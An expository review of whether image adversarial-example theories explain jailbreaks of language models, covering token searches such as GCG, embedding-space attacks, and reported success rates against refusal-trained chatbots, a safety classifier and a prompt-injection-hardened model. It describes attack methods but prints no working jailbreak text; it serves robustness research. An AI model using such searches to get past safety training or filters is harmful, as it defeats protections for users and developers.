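# Whether theories of adversarial examples in images explain attacks on language models

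## Theories built on images and the ways text differs

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give an output it should not. Researchers first studied the effect closely in image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues found that very small changes to a picture could produce large changes in a network's output, and researchers have since proposed several theories to explain why. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues applied the same idea to chatbots, looking for inputs that draw out text the developers had trained the model not to write. How much of the image theory applies to such attacks is unsettled, partly because it was developed for a different kind of input and a different kind of mistake.

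Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known image example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption to the reprinted picture in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

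A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and may change. In the panda case, the attacker wants a wrong label, knows the network's weights (and so can calculate how each pixel affects the answer), and may change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount, ε. This cap, called the perturbation budget, is commonly 8/255 of the pixel range. Some studies instead cap the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, or the number of pixels that differ. All these budgets are imperfect substitutes for the condition that the picture should still show the same thing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance within such a budget as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

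### How a language model reads, writes and refuses

A language model receives text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. Software splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of perhaps 512 real numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. The model's layers transform these vectors in sequence, and the vector for a token position at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model assigns each vocabulary entry a probability of being the next token. To generate an answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

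Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting model continues text fluently, but it follows instructions poorly and reproduces abuse from its training text. In a second, much shorter stage, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on tasks written as instructions and then adjusting it towards answers that human raters prefer. Refusal training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is any input that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway.

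The attacker is often the user, who has no need to hide anything, but may also be a third party who plants text in an email or web page that someone else's assistant will read. In either case, the threat model must specify whether the attacker can only type tokens or can also set the embedding vectors directly, to values that no token has. This distinction has no real counterpart in the panda case, and much of the evidence on language models depends on it.

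### Geometry: many input dimensions, few classes

One family of theories attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space. Each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one per label. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its edge, so nearly every point is close to one with a different label.

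*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a precise version for points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. If a classifier assigns at most half the sphere to a class, the region outside that class covers at least half. A classical theorem shows that expanding this region by a distance ε makes it cover almost the whole sphere. A random point of the class is therefore either misclassified already or within ε of another label, with probability at least 1 − U·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2). The factor U measures how concentrated the points of the class are, and equals 1 if they are spread evenly. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a 32-by-32 colour image, with ε = 0.1 and U = 1, fewer than one point in seven million is safe. The proof assumes nothing about neural networks and holds for any classifier.

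The theorem's weak point is U, because real images of one class are far from evenly spread. Pal and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that a robust classifier can exist only if class data concentrate in a very small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested for this concentration in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), using photographs of seeds and food and AI-generated pictures. Every class occupied a tiny volume, which shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. With their estimates, Shafahi's formula gave negative probabilities, which are uninformative. Yet attacks did get easier as resolution rose. For one network they had trained to resist attack on the seed images, the distortion sufficient for 90% success fell about thirtyfold between 64-by-64 and 400-by-400 pixels. The theorem does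 not explain this trend, and the researchers leave open whether the data or the design of the networks does. Shafahi and colleagues had themselves considered the data more important than dimension, because small colour photographs were far easier to attack than enlarged images of handwritten digits with almost the same number of dimensions.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, restated the idea for text as a mismatch between input and output dimensions. An image classifier takes in 150,528 numbers but chooses among only 1,000 labels, so an attacker can adjust far more inputs than there are outcomes to control. If this mismatch is what makes attacks possible, the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate should rise in direct proportion to the number of input dimensions the attacker controls. The hypothesis also predicts that an attack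 on embeddings would be about 500 times as strong per position as an attack on tokens, because a token is a choice among about 50,000, or some 16 bits, while an embedding of 512 numbers at 16 bits each has 8,192 bits. Per bit, the two attacks should be roughly equal.

### Linearity and steep functions

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simpler explanation, that many small changes add up to a large one. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the products. An attacker who raises each value that has a positive weight by ε, and lowers each value that has a negative weight by ε, increases the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The attacker's budget limits ε but not n. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5, although each change contributes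 only 0.00007 on average.

Although neural networks are nonlinear, designers build them largely from near-linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with a single-step attack. They computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each input value raises the model's error, and moved every value by ε in that direction. On handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range, which is a large change, the attack pushed the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. Such a simple attack would be unlikely to work if the gradient changed sharply between neighbouring inputs, so its success suggests that the networks behave almost linearly.

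The same worry can be stated without assuming linearity by using the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is K, two inputs a distance r apart give outputs at most K·r apart. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, explain how multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on the network's constant. The review also covers attention, the operation that combines information across tokens. Twenty layers that each at most double a change could together magnify it about a million times. If the winning label leads by a margin g, and the margin has Lipschitz constant K, no change shorter than g/K can overturn it. But a large K does not show that adversarial examples exist, as Szegedy and colleagues already pointed out.

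*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) offers an explanation, based on model size, of why training produces steep functions. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise warrants, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of √(nd/p), under fairly broad conditions on the data. A model with about as many parameters as examples therefore has a constant of at least about √d, and flattening it takes about d times as many parameters. The paper's "highly speculative" estimate is that robust recognition on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Later work summarised in *Does Order Matter* (2026) extends the law to other data distributions and to the error measures that classifiers commonly use.

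Applied to text, this family of theories implies that many small shifts in the embedding vectors, each harmless alone, should together change a model's answer, and that the gradient should show which shifts to make. An attacker should need a larger shift when the model's output is less sensitive to small changes in the embeddings of a request.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

In both accounts so far, the adversarial direction is a meaningless by-product of dimension or slope. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the direction often carries real information. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the data, meaning that f tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average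 stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Useful features that fail this second test are called non-robust. Training for accuracy doesn't favor robust features, so a classifier can learn to recognize cats by a faint texture that correlates with them as readily as by their ears. The paper's main evidence is that classifiers trained on images in which only non-robust features matched the labels still did well on ordinary test images.

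The account explains transfer, in which an attack made for one model also works on another, better than its rivals do. Two networks trained on similar data will learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses a feature in one is likely to reverse it in the other. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that non-robust features cause all adversarial examples, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that exploit no such feature.

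Applied to language models, the theory suggests that a string that looks like nonsense to a reader should still carry a statistical signal the model learned from its training text. An adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search and appended to a request, should therefore transfer between models, and more often between those with similar training data.

### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether the amount of data that suffices for accuracy also suffices for robustness. They studied a very simple classification problem, with two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions. Each point equals y·θ plus random noise, where y is the label and θ is a fixed vector of length √d. In a single coordinate, the signal is about 1 and the noise has a typical size of order d^(1/4), so the noise hides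 the signal. When all d coordinates are combined, the signal exceeds the noise. A linear classifier that uses one labelled example as its weight vector therefore has at most 1% error on new points, with high probability.

An attacker who may move every coordinate by ε can exploit noise in the weights, as in the linear argument above. Weights copied from one example consist mostly of noise of size d^(1/4), so the attacker can shift the score by about ε·d·d^(1/4). The margin without an attack is only about d, which is smaller than this shift when d is large. Averaging n examples divides both the noise and the shift by √n, so the shift falls below the margin once n reaches the order of ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any learning algorithm does hardly better under attack than a coin toss. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about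 √d times more data than ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor. At 10,000 dimensions, the increase is on the order of 100 times.

Results on real images were similar. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network trained against attacks resisted them on all its training images but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with 87% of unaltered ones. This looks like a failure to generalise from limited data, though it does not prove that more data would have closed the gap.

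If the same holds for language models, training on more attacked examples should keep improving a model's resistance after its ordinary ability has levelled off. A model trained on few attacks should withstand those but fail on new ones.

### Five ways in which text differs

All four theories describe a point that moves a short distance in a continuous space and gets a wrong label. Attacks on chat models differ from this in at least five ways, and these differences do not weaken the theories equally.

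Text is discrete, so the smallest possible edit replaces one token with another, whose embedding may lie far away. A pixel, by comparison, can change by one part in 255. Carlini and colleagues considered ordinary gradient descent unlikely to work on tokens for this reason. Attackers instead use the gradient to propose token swaps, in a line of methods that *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) traces from HotFlip in 2018 to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023. Discreteness is a bigger problem for the linear theory than for the others, because a gradient describes a function only near the point where it is computed, and a token swap may land far from that point.

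Some geometric results also cover discrete inputs. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, measured a change to an input by the number of positions altered rather than by length. They showed that for any classifier with a non-negligible error rate, an attacker can turn almost every input into an error by changing on the order of √n of its n positions. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) adds a method that finds such changes in a practical amount of computing time. Both results assume that the positions are statistically independent. Words in a sentence are not, so neither result applies directly to text.

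Discreteness also complicates the argument from scarce data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of a clean input is either +1 or −1, and rounding each attacked coordinate to the nearer value removed the need for extra data. Rounding an embedding to the nearest token might similarly remove a small shift, but it cannot undo a token swap, because the new token is also valid.

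Researchers also have no agreed small distance within which a text keeps its meaning. Adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve the sense. Rando and colleagues argue that a deeper difference lies in the goal of the attack. Image researchers need a budget, or limit on changes to the input, because anyone can turn a cat into a dog by replacing the whole picture. A chat model should never produce harmful instructions, whatever the input, so nearly every text counts as a permitted attack. This poses a difficulty for all four theories, which presuppose a budget. A non-robust feature, for example, is defined only relative to a set of allowed changes.

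Attackers can add tokens as well as change them. An image has a fixed number of pixels, but a prompt can grow up to the model's input limit. Carlini and colleagues describe the attacker's text as usually sitting between two fixed parts, the earlier conversation and a marker that opens the model's turn. The attacker chooses the length of this text and so, in terms of the dimension theory, can add input dimensions at will. The original request can stay intact, so in one sense the attacker has not perturbed anything.

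A language model's output is a long sequence. Predicting a single token already means choosing among some 50,000 classes, and a continuation of t tokens has 50,000^t possibilities. Fort points out that for long enough targets, the outputs to be controlled outnumber the inputs under control, which reverses the usual imbalance. Regions with different outputs then need not border one another, and adversarial examples should become scarce. However, a jailbreak seldom requires one exact text. Thousands of different answers would count as compliance, and if all that matters is whether the model complies or refuses, the problem may shrink back to two classes. The dimension theory's prediction for a given attack depends on which count is right for that attack. Success is also harder to measure, since no formula defines a harmful answer. Early studies searched the output for set phrases, while later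 ones mostly used another language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues note that such judges often count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless.

Finally, a jailbreak breaks a policy that developers added late in training. An image classifier learns to recognise pandas throughout its training, whereas a chat model spends most of its training learning to continue text of every sort and learns to refuse only afterwards, from far less data. A jailbreak may therefore work by bringing back what the model would have done before refusal training, rather than by creating a new error. None of the four theories accounts for the order in which a model learned things, but that order affects how they apply. In Schmidt's result, for instance, the number of examples would presumably be the number of refusal examples, not the trillions of tokens that came before.

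With those reservations, each family still makes a claim about text that experiments can contradict.

| Theory | Prediction for text | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry and dimension | The length of output an attacker can dictate grows in proportion to the input dimensions under the attacker's control, whether through tokens or embeddings | Control that does not grow with added dimensions, or that differs greatly per bit between tokens and embeddings |
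| Linearity and large Lipschitz constants | Many slight embedding shifts along the gradient add up to a changed answer, and flatter models need larger shifts | Gradients that point to useless changes, or flatter models that break just as easily |
| Non-robust features | Strings that look like nonsense carry signals learned from data, and transfer best between models with similar training data | Working strings that carry no such signal, or transfer unrelated to shared training data |
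| Sample complexity | Resistance to new attacks keeps rising with more attacked training examples after ordinary ability has levelled off | Broad resistance from few examples, or no gain from many more |

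## Early token searches that made chat models look robust

Testing any of these predictions on text requires an attack that finds adversarial inputs where they exist. In 2023, researchers at first had no such attack. Carlini and colleagues ran two published token searches, ARCA and GBDA, against Vicuna, an open chatbot whose developers had tuned it to avoid toxic replies. The searches almost always failed. If they were reliable, light safety training had made a chatbot robust, which a decade of work had not achieved for image models. The researchers suspected that the searches were missing adversarial inputs, and they built a test to check.

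In the original experiment, the attacker could insert up to 30 tokens into the user's side of a conversation, and succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. With the inserted tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of attempts on GPT-2, an older model with no chat training, 61% on LLaMA, which had chat training but no safety tuning, and 8% on Vicuna, which had both. GBDA succeeded in 16%, 10% and 1% of attempts on the same models. When the tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded in only 2% of attempts on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna. Moving the tokens further from the answer was enough to defeat the search on LLaMA, even without safety tuning, so the drop from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna may not be due to safety tuning either.

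### A test with known answers

To tell whether a model was robust or the search was weak, Carlini and colleagues needed cases in which a successful attack was known to exist. They found them by brute force on GPT-2, which takes little compute to run. They put many different token sequences in front of a fragment of Wikipedia text, using a million random ones when there were too many to try them all, and recorded which token the model produced next. After "Barack", the model nearly always produces "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it is likely to produce a closing bracket. The researchers chose the rarest next token as the target and kept cases in which about one sequence in a million produced it.

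The search then received the fragment, the target and between 2 and 20 free tokens. Any sequence that produced the target counted as a success, even if brute force had found a different one. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many free tokens, which should make solutions more plentiful, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

A failed search is strong evidence that no adversarial text exists only if the search usually finds such texts when they do exist. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an adversarial text exists for some target, and ARCA then fails to find one. If ARCA finds 11.1% of the solutions that exist, the observer should lower the estimate to about 47%. If it found 99% of them, the same failure would lower the estimate to about 1%. An attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because each success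 proves that an adversarial input exists, but a failure means little until someone has measured the search on cases with known answers.

The 11.1% may not apply to chatbots. The targets were harmless and deliberately rare, and many more than one text in a million may work as a jailbreak when any compliant answer counts. The test also could not show that Vicuna had any adversarial texts that the searches missed. Evidence on that point came from models that accept pictures.

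### The same chatbot attacked through images

In these models, an encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, which the language model reads alongside the text embeddings. The attacker can adjust pixels by following the gradient, as in the panda example. Carlini and colleagues attacked four such models, starting from random images and trying to make the models output toxic phrases from the same collection. They succeeded every time, within 500 steps, and the final images stayed close to the originals. Attacking LLaVA took less than a quarter of the distortion that attacking LLaMA Adapter did, although the two systems work in much the same way.

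MiniGPT-4 allows the closest comparison, because its developers had attached an image encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. At most 8% of the token attacks on Vicuna had succeeded, but all the image attacks on MiniGPT-4 did. Vicuna's safety tuning had evidently left many inputs that lead to toxic text. It was still unclear whether any of them could be typed, since an image, like an embedding-space attack, can give the model vectors that don't correspond to any token. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better search would break text-only models as well.

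Researchers had made the same mistake with image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how defences published at leading conferences regularly fell to variants of simple, known attacks. One common cause of the mistake was that a defence made the gradient uninformative, so attacks that followed the gradient stalled even though adversarial images still existed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018.

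Discrete tokens have a similar effect without anyone intending it. The image theories explain why adversarial inputs exist, but explain less about how hard they are to find. This gap hardly mattered for undefended image classifiers, because a gradient attack finds the examples almost at once with little compute. For text, however, a low success rate is not evidence against any of the theories until the search has passed a test like the one on GPT-2.

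### Why the gradient misjudges a token swap

Evidence for the conjecture came within the year. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* and used it to make Vicuna-7B write exact harmful strings, which averaged 16 tokens across the full collection. GCG succeeded on 88% of them. An older method, AutoPrompt, reached 25%, and GBDA and a similar method, PEZ, reached 0%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with stronger safety training, GCG reached 57% and AutoPrompt 3%. The task was easier than the 2023 chat experiment in that the attacker wrote the whole user message, but much harder in that the model had to produce long strings word for word.

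GCG starts by calculating a gradient with respect to the choice of token, even though that choice is discrete. The choice at one position can be written as a list with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. The model multiplies this list by its table of embeddings, so the gradient with respect to each entry is well defined. The attacker wants to reduce the loss, which is high when the model assigns the desired output a low probability. A single backward pass through the network estimates how each possible token swap at every position would change the loss.

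The estimate is linear. If the current token has embedding v, a candidate has embedding w, and g is the gradient of the loss at v, the predicted change in loss is g·(w − v). For a smooth function, the error in this prediction grows roughly with the square of the distance between v and w, and with how sharply the function curves. An attacker changing an image can reduce the error by taking smaller steps, since halving a step halves the predicted gain but cuts the error to about a quarter. An attacker swapping tokens has to go from v to w in one step, so the prediction is good only if the slope stays about the same across the vectors in between, which no text produces.

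*Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of candidate tokens with the ranking given by their actual losses. Agreement was 0.044, on a coefficient that equals 1 for identical rankings and is near 0 for unrelated ones. It rose to 0.285 when the gradient's ranking also penalised tokens whose embeddings lay far from the current one. An increase is what one would expect if distance causes much of the ranking error, though 0.285 is still poor agreement.

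GCG therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of token swaps. It samples swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, keeps the best and repeats. These checks take up most of the computing time, as *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) points out. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that with an accurate gradient, the attacker could skip the checks and take the top candidate each time. AutoPrompt also checks a shortlist, but it chooses one position before comparing swaps, whereas GCG compares swaps across all positions. Zou and colleagues found that this apparently minor difference had a large effect even when both methods checked the same number of candidates.

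The evidence for the linear theory is mixed. The theory suggests that the gradient should show an attacker which changes to make, but it hardly does so for single token swaps. Yet searches that ignore the gradient do much worse. *Claudini* (2026) compared 33 published methods at equal computing budgets, scoring each by its average loss on the same kind of task. GCG averaged 4.43, and the best of the methods classed as gradient-free averaged 10.51. The comparison removed parts that some gradient-free methods rely on for jailbreaks, so the gap may overstate their weakness. Even if the gradient is only slightly better than chance at picking each swap, it can help a lot over a long search, provided that something else checks the swaps it picks.

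### How measured robustness changes with the search

The task in *Claudini* resembles the brute-force test of 2023. Each method had to find a fifteen-token prompt that made a model write ten randomly chosen tokens. Such a prompt should exist, because fifteen tokens can hold the ten and an instruction to repeat them. *Claudini* also gave AI coding agents the library of 33 methods with their scores, and had them write and test new ones. The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, which was enough to beat every earlier method on average.

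| Search method | Carlini and colleagues: GPT-2 cases solved, no extra tokens | Zou and colleagues: exact harmful strings, Vicuna-7B | *Claudini*: average loss on random targets, five models (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 3.1% | 0% | 11.01 |
| AutoPrompt | not tested | 25% | 9.24 |
| ARCA | 11.1% | not tested | 7.11 |
| GCG | not tested | 88% | 4.43 |
| Best agent-designed methods | not tested | not tested | 1.85 |

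The two searches that had made Vicuna look robust perform much worse than GCG, which in turn performs much worse than the newest methods. One of the two best agent-designed methods comes from a family of searches that relax tokens into continuous vectors and convert them back later. GBDA and PEZ belong to the same family, so their failures in 2023 did not show that the approach could not work.

Even the newer searches miss solutions. An agent running GPT-5.5 noticed that it could start the search from a prompt containing the target itself, which brought the loss on Qwen-2.5-7B down to 0.04, whereas GCG had finished at 7.62. The researchers excluded this shortcut from the main comparison because it doesn't measure how well a method searches, but it confirms that much better solutions existed. No single search is strongest on every model. On Llama-2-7B, a carefully tuned GCG reached a loss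 of 3.05, clearly better than either of the two agent-designed methods that tied for the best average.

The differences also appear in models built for security. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 test queries about weapons of mass destruction, the best earlier method got past it 48% of the time and the best agent-designed method 80%, with the same computing budget. A developer who had tested it with only the older methods could have reported that it stopped more than half of the attacks. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model trained to ignore instructions that a third party has planted in its input. The best earlier method succeeded against it 82% of the time, after extensive tuning, and the best new ones 100%.

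Nasr and colleagues found larger gaps when they attacked 12 published defences with searches adapted to each one. Attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but most now failed more than 90% of the time. For the defence used in Meta-SecAlign, attack success rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96%. Part of this gap comes from fitting the attack to the defence, so it does not measure the effect of search effort alone. That effect is easier to isolate in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, which attacked a document-retrieval model before and after adversarial training. The training seemed to reduce attack success much more when the search budget was small than when it was larger.

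Using the same search budget for every request can also mislead, because some requests need a much longer search than others. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) let their search continue on each harmful request until it succeeded. They tested 40 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and report success on every request for every model. The search took an average of 13.68 rounds, each of up to ten optimization steps, but one request to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B took 402 rounds and one to Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL took 926.

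When Xiu and colleagues compared their method with older ones, they capped every search at the equivalent of 30 rounds. The median request for GPT-OSS-20B took 31 rounds, so the same search would have succeeded on roughly 50% of requests under the cap and 100% without it. For MiMo-7B-RL, the median was only 2 rounds, but one request took 926, more than half the total for all 100 requests, so an average is of little use to a developer assessing a model like this.

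The 100% success rate may be somewhat too high. An automated judge scored the responses, and a search that runs for hundreds of rounds gives the judge hundreds of chances to count a failed attack as a success. The judge also used nearly the same criteria that the search used to choose its targets, so some of the longest runs may have ended in a judging error. Even with those errors corrected, the capped figure would be a poor measure of robustness, because the attack succeeded on many requests soon after the cap.

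### Search cost as protection

One reply is that none of this matters much if the search takes enough computation. Security engineers have long rated systems by their work factor, the computing effort needed to break them. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to language models. They argue that defenders don't need perfect robustness, only for attacks to take too much computation to be worth making. They measure this effort as the number of arithmetic operations needed for attacks to succeed on half of a set of test requests.

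Their results give the reply some support. To reach 50% success, GCG needed 20 trillion operations per request on the version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and 400 trillion on the version with 7 billion, a twentyfold increase. Part of that increase is due to the larger model's size, since a model with 14 times as many parameters takes more compute to run. But making token searches harder does little good if attackers can switch to a method that needs less compute. Stock templates, which wrap a request in a role-play or an encoding, needed only 2.8 times as much compute on the larger model as on the smaller one. They took 23 trillion operations on the larger model, about a seventeenth of what GCG needed.

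Even GCG does not need much computing. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran it on 200 requests in 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. An attacker can also reuse a suffix that transfers to other requests or models, which reduces the computing needed per attack. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where breaking a system would take more computing than current technology can supply. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours lacks that kind of security.

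The measured effort needed to attack a model also depends on the search used. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten steps and recorded the effort as infinite if a method had not reached 50% success by then, as happened with GCG on one version of the Tulu 3 model. Zou and colleagues had run GCG for hundreds of steps, so the infinite value may mean only that ten were too few. Better search methods can reduce the effort without any change to the model. When Xiu and colleagues compared methods on Llama-3-8B, GCG took 16.1 hours to run on the test requests and succeeded on 42% of them, while their own search took 3.7 hours and succeeded on all of them.

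## Attacks on embedding vectors compared with attacks on tokens

Searching for an attack is much easier when the attacker can set embedding vectors directly. A vector can move in small steps along the gradient, as a pixel can, so a failed attack is better evidence about the model than it would be with tokens. Experimenters can also vary the size of the attacked input and the size of the output they try to force separately, which they can't do with image classifiers. In 2023, Fort used both properties in the most direct test yet of the dimension theory on language models.

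### Dictating exact output

Fort tested eight small models, none trained to refuse requests. Each trial used a context of random tokens and a target of t random tokens. The attacker could add any vector to the embeddings of the first a positions, and had 300 optimization steps to make the target more probable. An attack succeeded if the model then generated the exact target when always choosing its most probable next token.

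Short targets nearly always succeeded and long ones nearly always failed. Fort took the length at which the success rate fell to 50% as the maximum, t_max. The dimension theory predicts that this maximum grows in proportion to the number of attacked positions:

t_max = κa

The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens an attacker can control by altering one vector. The results for Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters, fell on a straight line with κ at about 119. Fort then changed the dimensions in two other ways. Letting the attacker alter only a random fraction f of the numbers in each vector should multiply t_max by f. Requiring the same added vectors to produce n different targets after n different contexts should divide t_max by n. The results for all twelve combinations of a, f and n fell close to the line t_max = κfa/n, with κ at about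 128.

In Fort's attacks on Pythia-70M, the distance between the attacked position and the target made surprisingly little difference. Up to 100 intervening tokens had no visible effect, and one attacked vector 2,000 tokens back still controlled about 8 tokens, a third of the usual number. The ARCA token search, however, became almost completely ineffective on LLaMA when a user's question came between the inserted tokens and the answer. Fort's result is for a different model, but it suggests that ARCA failed more because of its search method than because of the distance.

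### Attack resistance in bits

The multiplier depends on the length of a model's vectors and the size of its vocabulary, so Fort converted both sides to bits. One embedding consists of d numbers stored with p bits each, and an attacker who sets it controls dp bits. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits, so the κ tokens that the vector dictates amount to κ·log₂V bits. If the attacker must spend χ bits of input for each bit of output, then dp = χ·κ·log₂V, and therefore

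χ = dp / (κ·log₂V)

Fort defines the attack resistance, χ, as the number of embedding bits an attacker must control to dictate one bit of output. In Pythia-70M, an embedding has d = 512 dimensions at p = 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits in total. The vocabulary has V = 50,304 tokens, so one output token takes about 15.6 bits. By controlling one embedding, an attacker can dictate κ = 24.2 output tokens (a measured value), or about 378 bits. This gives a χ of about 21.7, while the simplest version of the theory would give 1.

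The theory predicts that χ should be roughly the same for every model, so that κ rises in proportion to d, but it doesn't predict the value of χ. Fort found χ between 15.0 and 25.0 for five Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with no clear trend in size. χ was higher in the other three models: 26.8 for Phi-1.5, 28.9 for TinyStories-33M and 49.0 for Phi-1. Fort describes the values as surprisingly constant, which is fair for the Pythia family but less so for the whole set. Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B all have vectors of 2,048 numbers and almost the same vocabulary size, yet one vector controls about 43 tokens in Phi-1, 78 in Phi-1.5 and 128 in Pythia-1.4B. Dimension therefore can't explain this threefold difference.

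### Tokens and vectors compared bit for bit

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens. The search went through the attacked positions in order, tried every vocabulary entry at each one, and kept the entry that made the target most probable. It had to replace 11.7 tokens to force one chosen output token, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four. Dividing the number of output tokens by the number of replaced tokens gives 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120, which Fort averages to a token multiplier of 0.12. Since input and output tokens carry the same number of bits, χ for this attack is 1/0.12, or about 8.3.

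If both kinds of attack had the same χ, a replaced token should dictate 24.2 × 15.6 / 8,192, or about 0.046 output tokens. The measured figure is 2.6 times as large, so a vector was about 200 times as strong as a token in the same position, not about 500 times as the theory predicted. Fort writes in the introduction that the two attacks are within a factor of two of each other, but the paper's comparison table gives 2.6. The exact ratio depends on how one averages the three measurements. Giving more weight to the more precise ones yields about 0.1 output tokens per replaced token, which is close to twice the predicted value.

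That is a good result for such a simple theory. But the agreement depends on two choices, either of which could shift it by more than the remaining gap. One is the value of p, the number of bits used to store each number, whether or not those bits affect the output. Storing the same model with 32 bits per number would double χ for vector attacks without changing the attack. If only about 6 of the 16 bits mattered, the two values of χ would match, and Fort thinks the model probably doesn't use all 16.

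The other is the token search, which fixed each position once and never returned to it. A better search would presumably control more output tokens per input token, which would widen the gap. The fifteen-token prompts for ten random tokens in *Claudini* would amount to 0.67 output tokens per input token, more than five times Fort's figure, though they require a model that follows instructions. A wider gap would also fit Fort's explanation for the advantage of tokens, which is that the model learned to respond to tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors in training.

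### How much text one vector can hold

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran almost the same experiment, but to find out how far a model's input could be compressed. They optimized a vector for each passage of text and looked for the longest passage that the model could reproduce with more than 99% of tokens correct. Their theoretical limit on tokens per vector, dp/log₂V, is Fort's formula with χ set to 1.

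The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. With random words as the text, one vector added about 77 correct tokens in Pythia-410M and 144 in Pythia-1.4B, compared with Fort's 70 and 128 for random tokens. The results differ more for Pythia-160M, at 61 compared with Fort's 36. Both studies found that a vector controlled less output in Pythia-2.8B than in Pythia-1.4B, although vectors in the larger model have a quarter more dimensions. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Sixteen vectors held 7,168 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, seven-eighths of sixteen times a single vector's capacity.

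| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Fort: random tokens dictated per vector (κ) | Fort: attack resistance (χ) | Kuratov and colleagues: longest book passage from one vector, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 80 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 | 160 |
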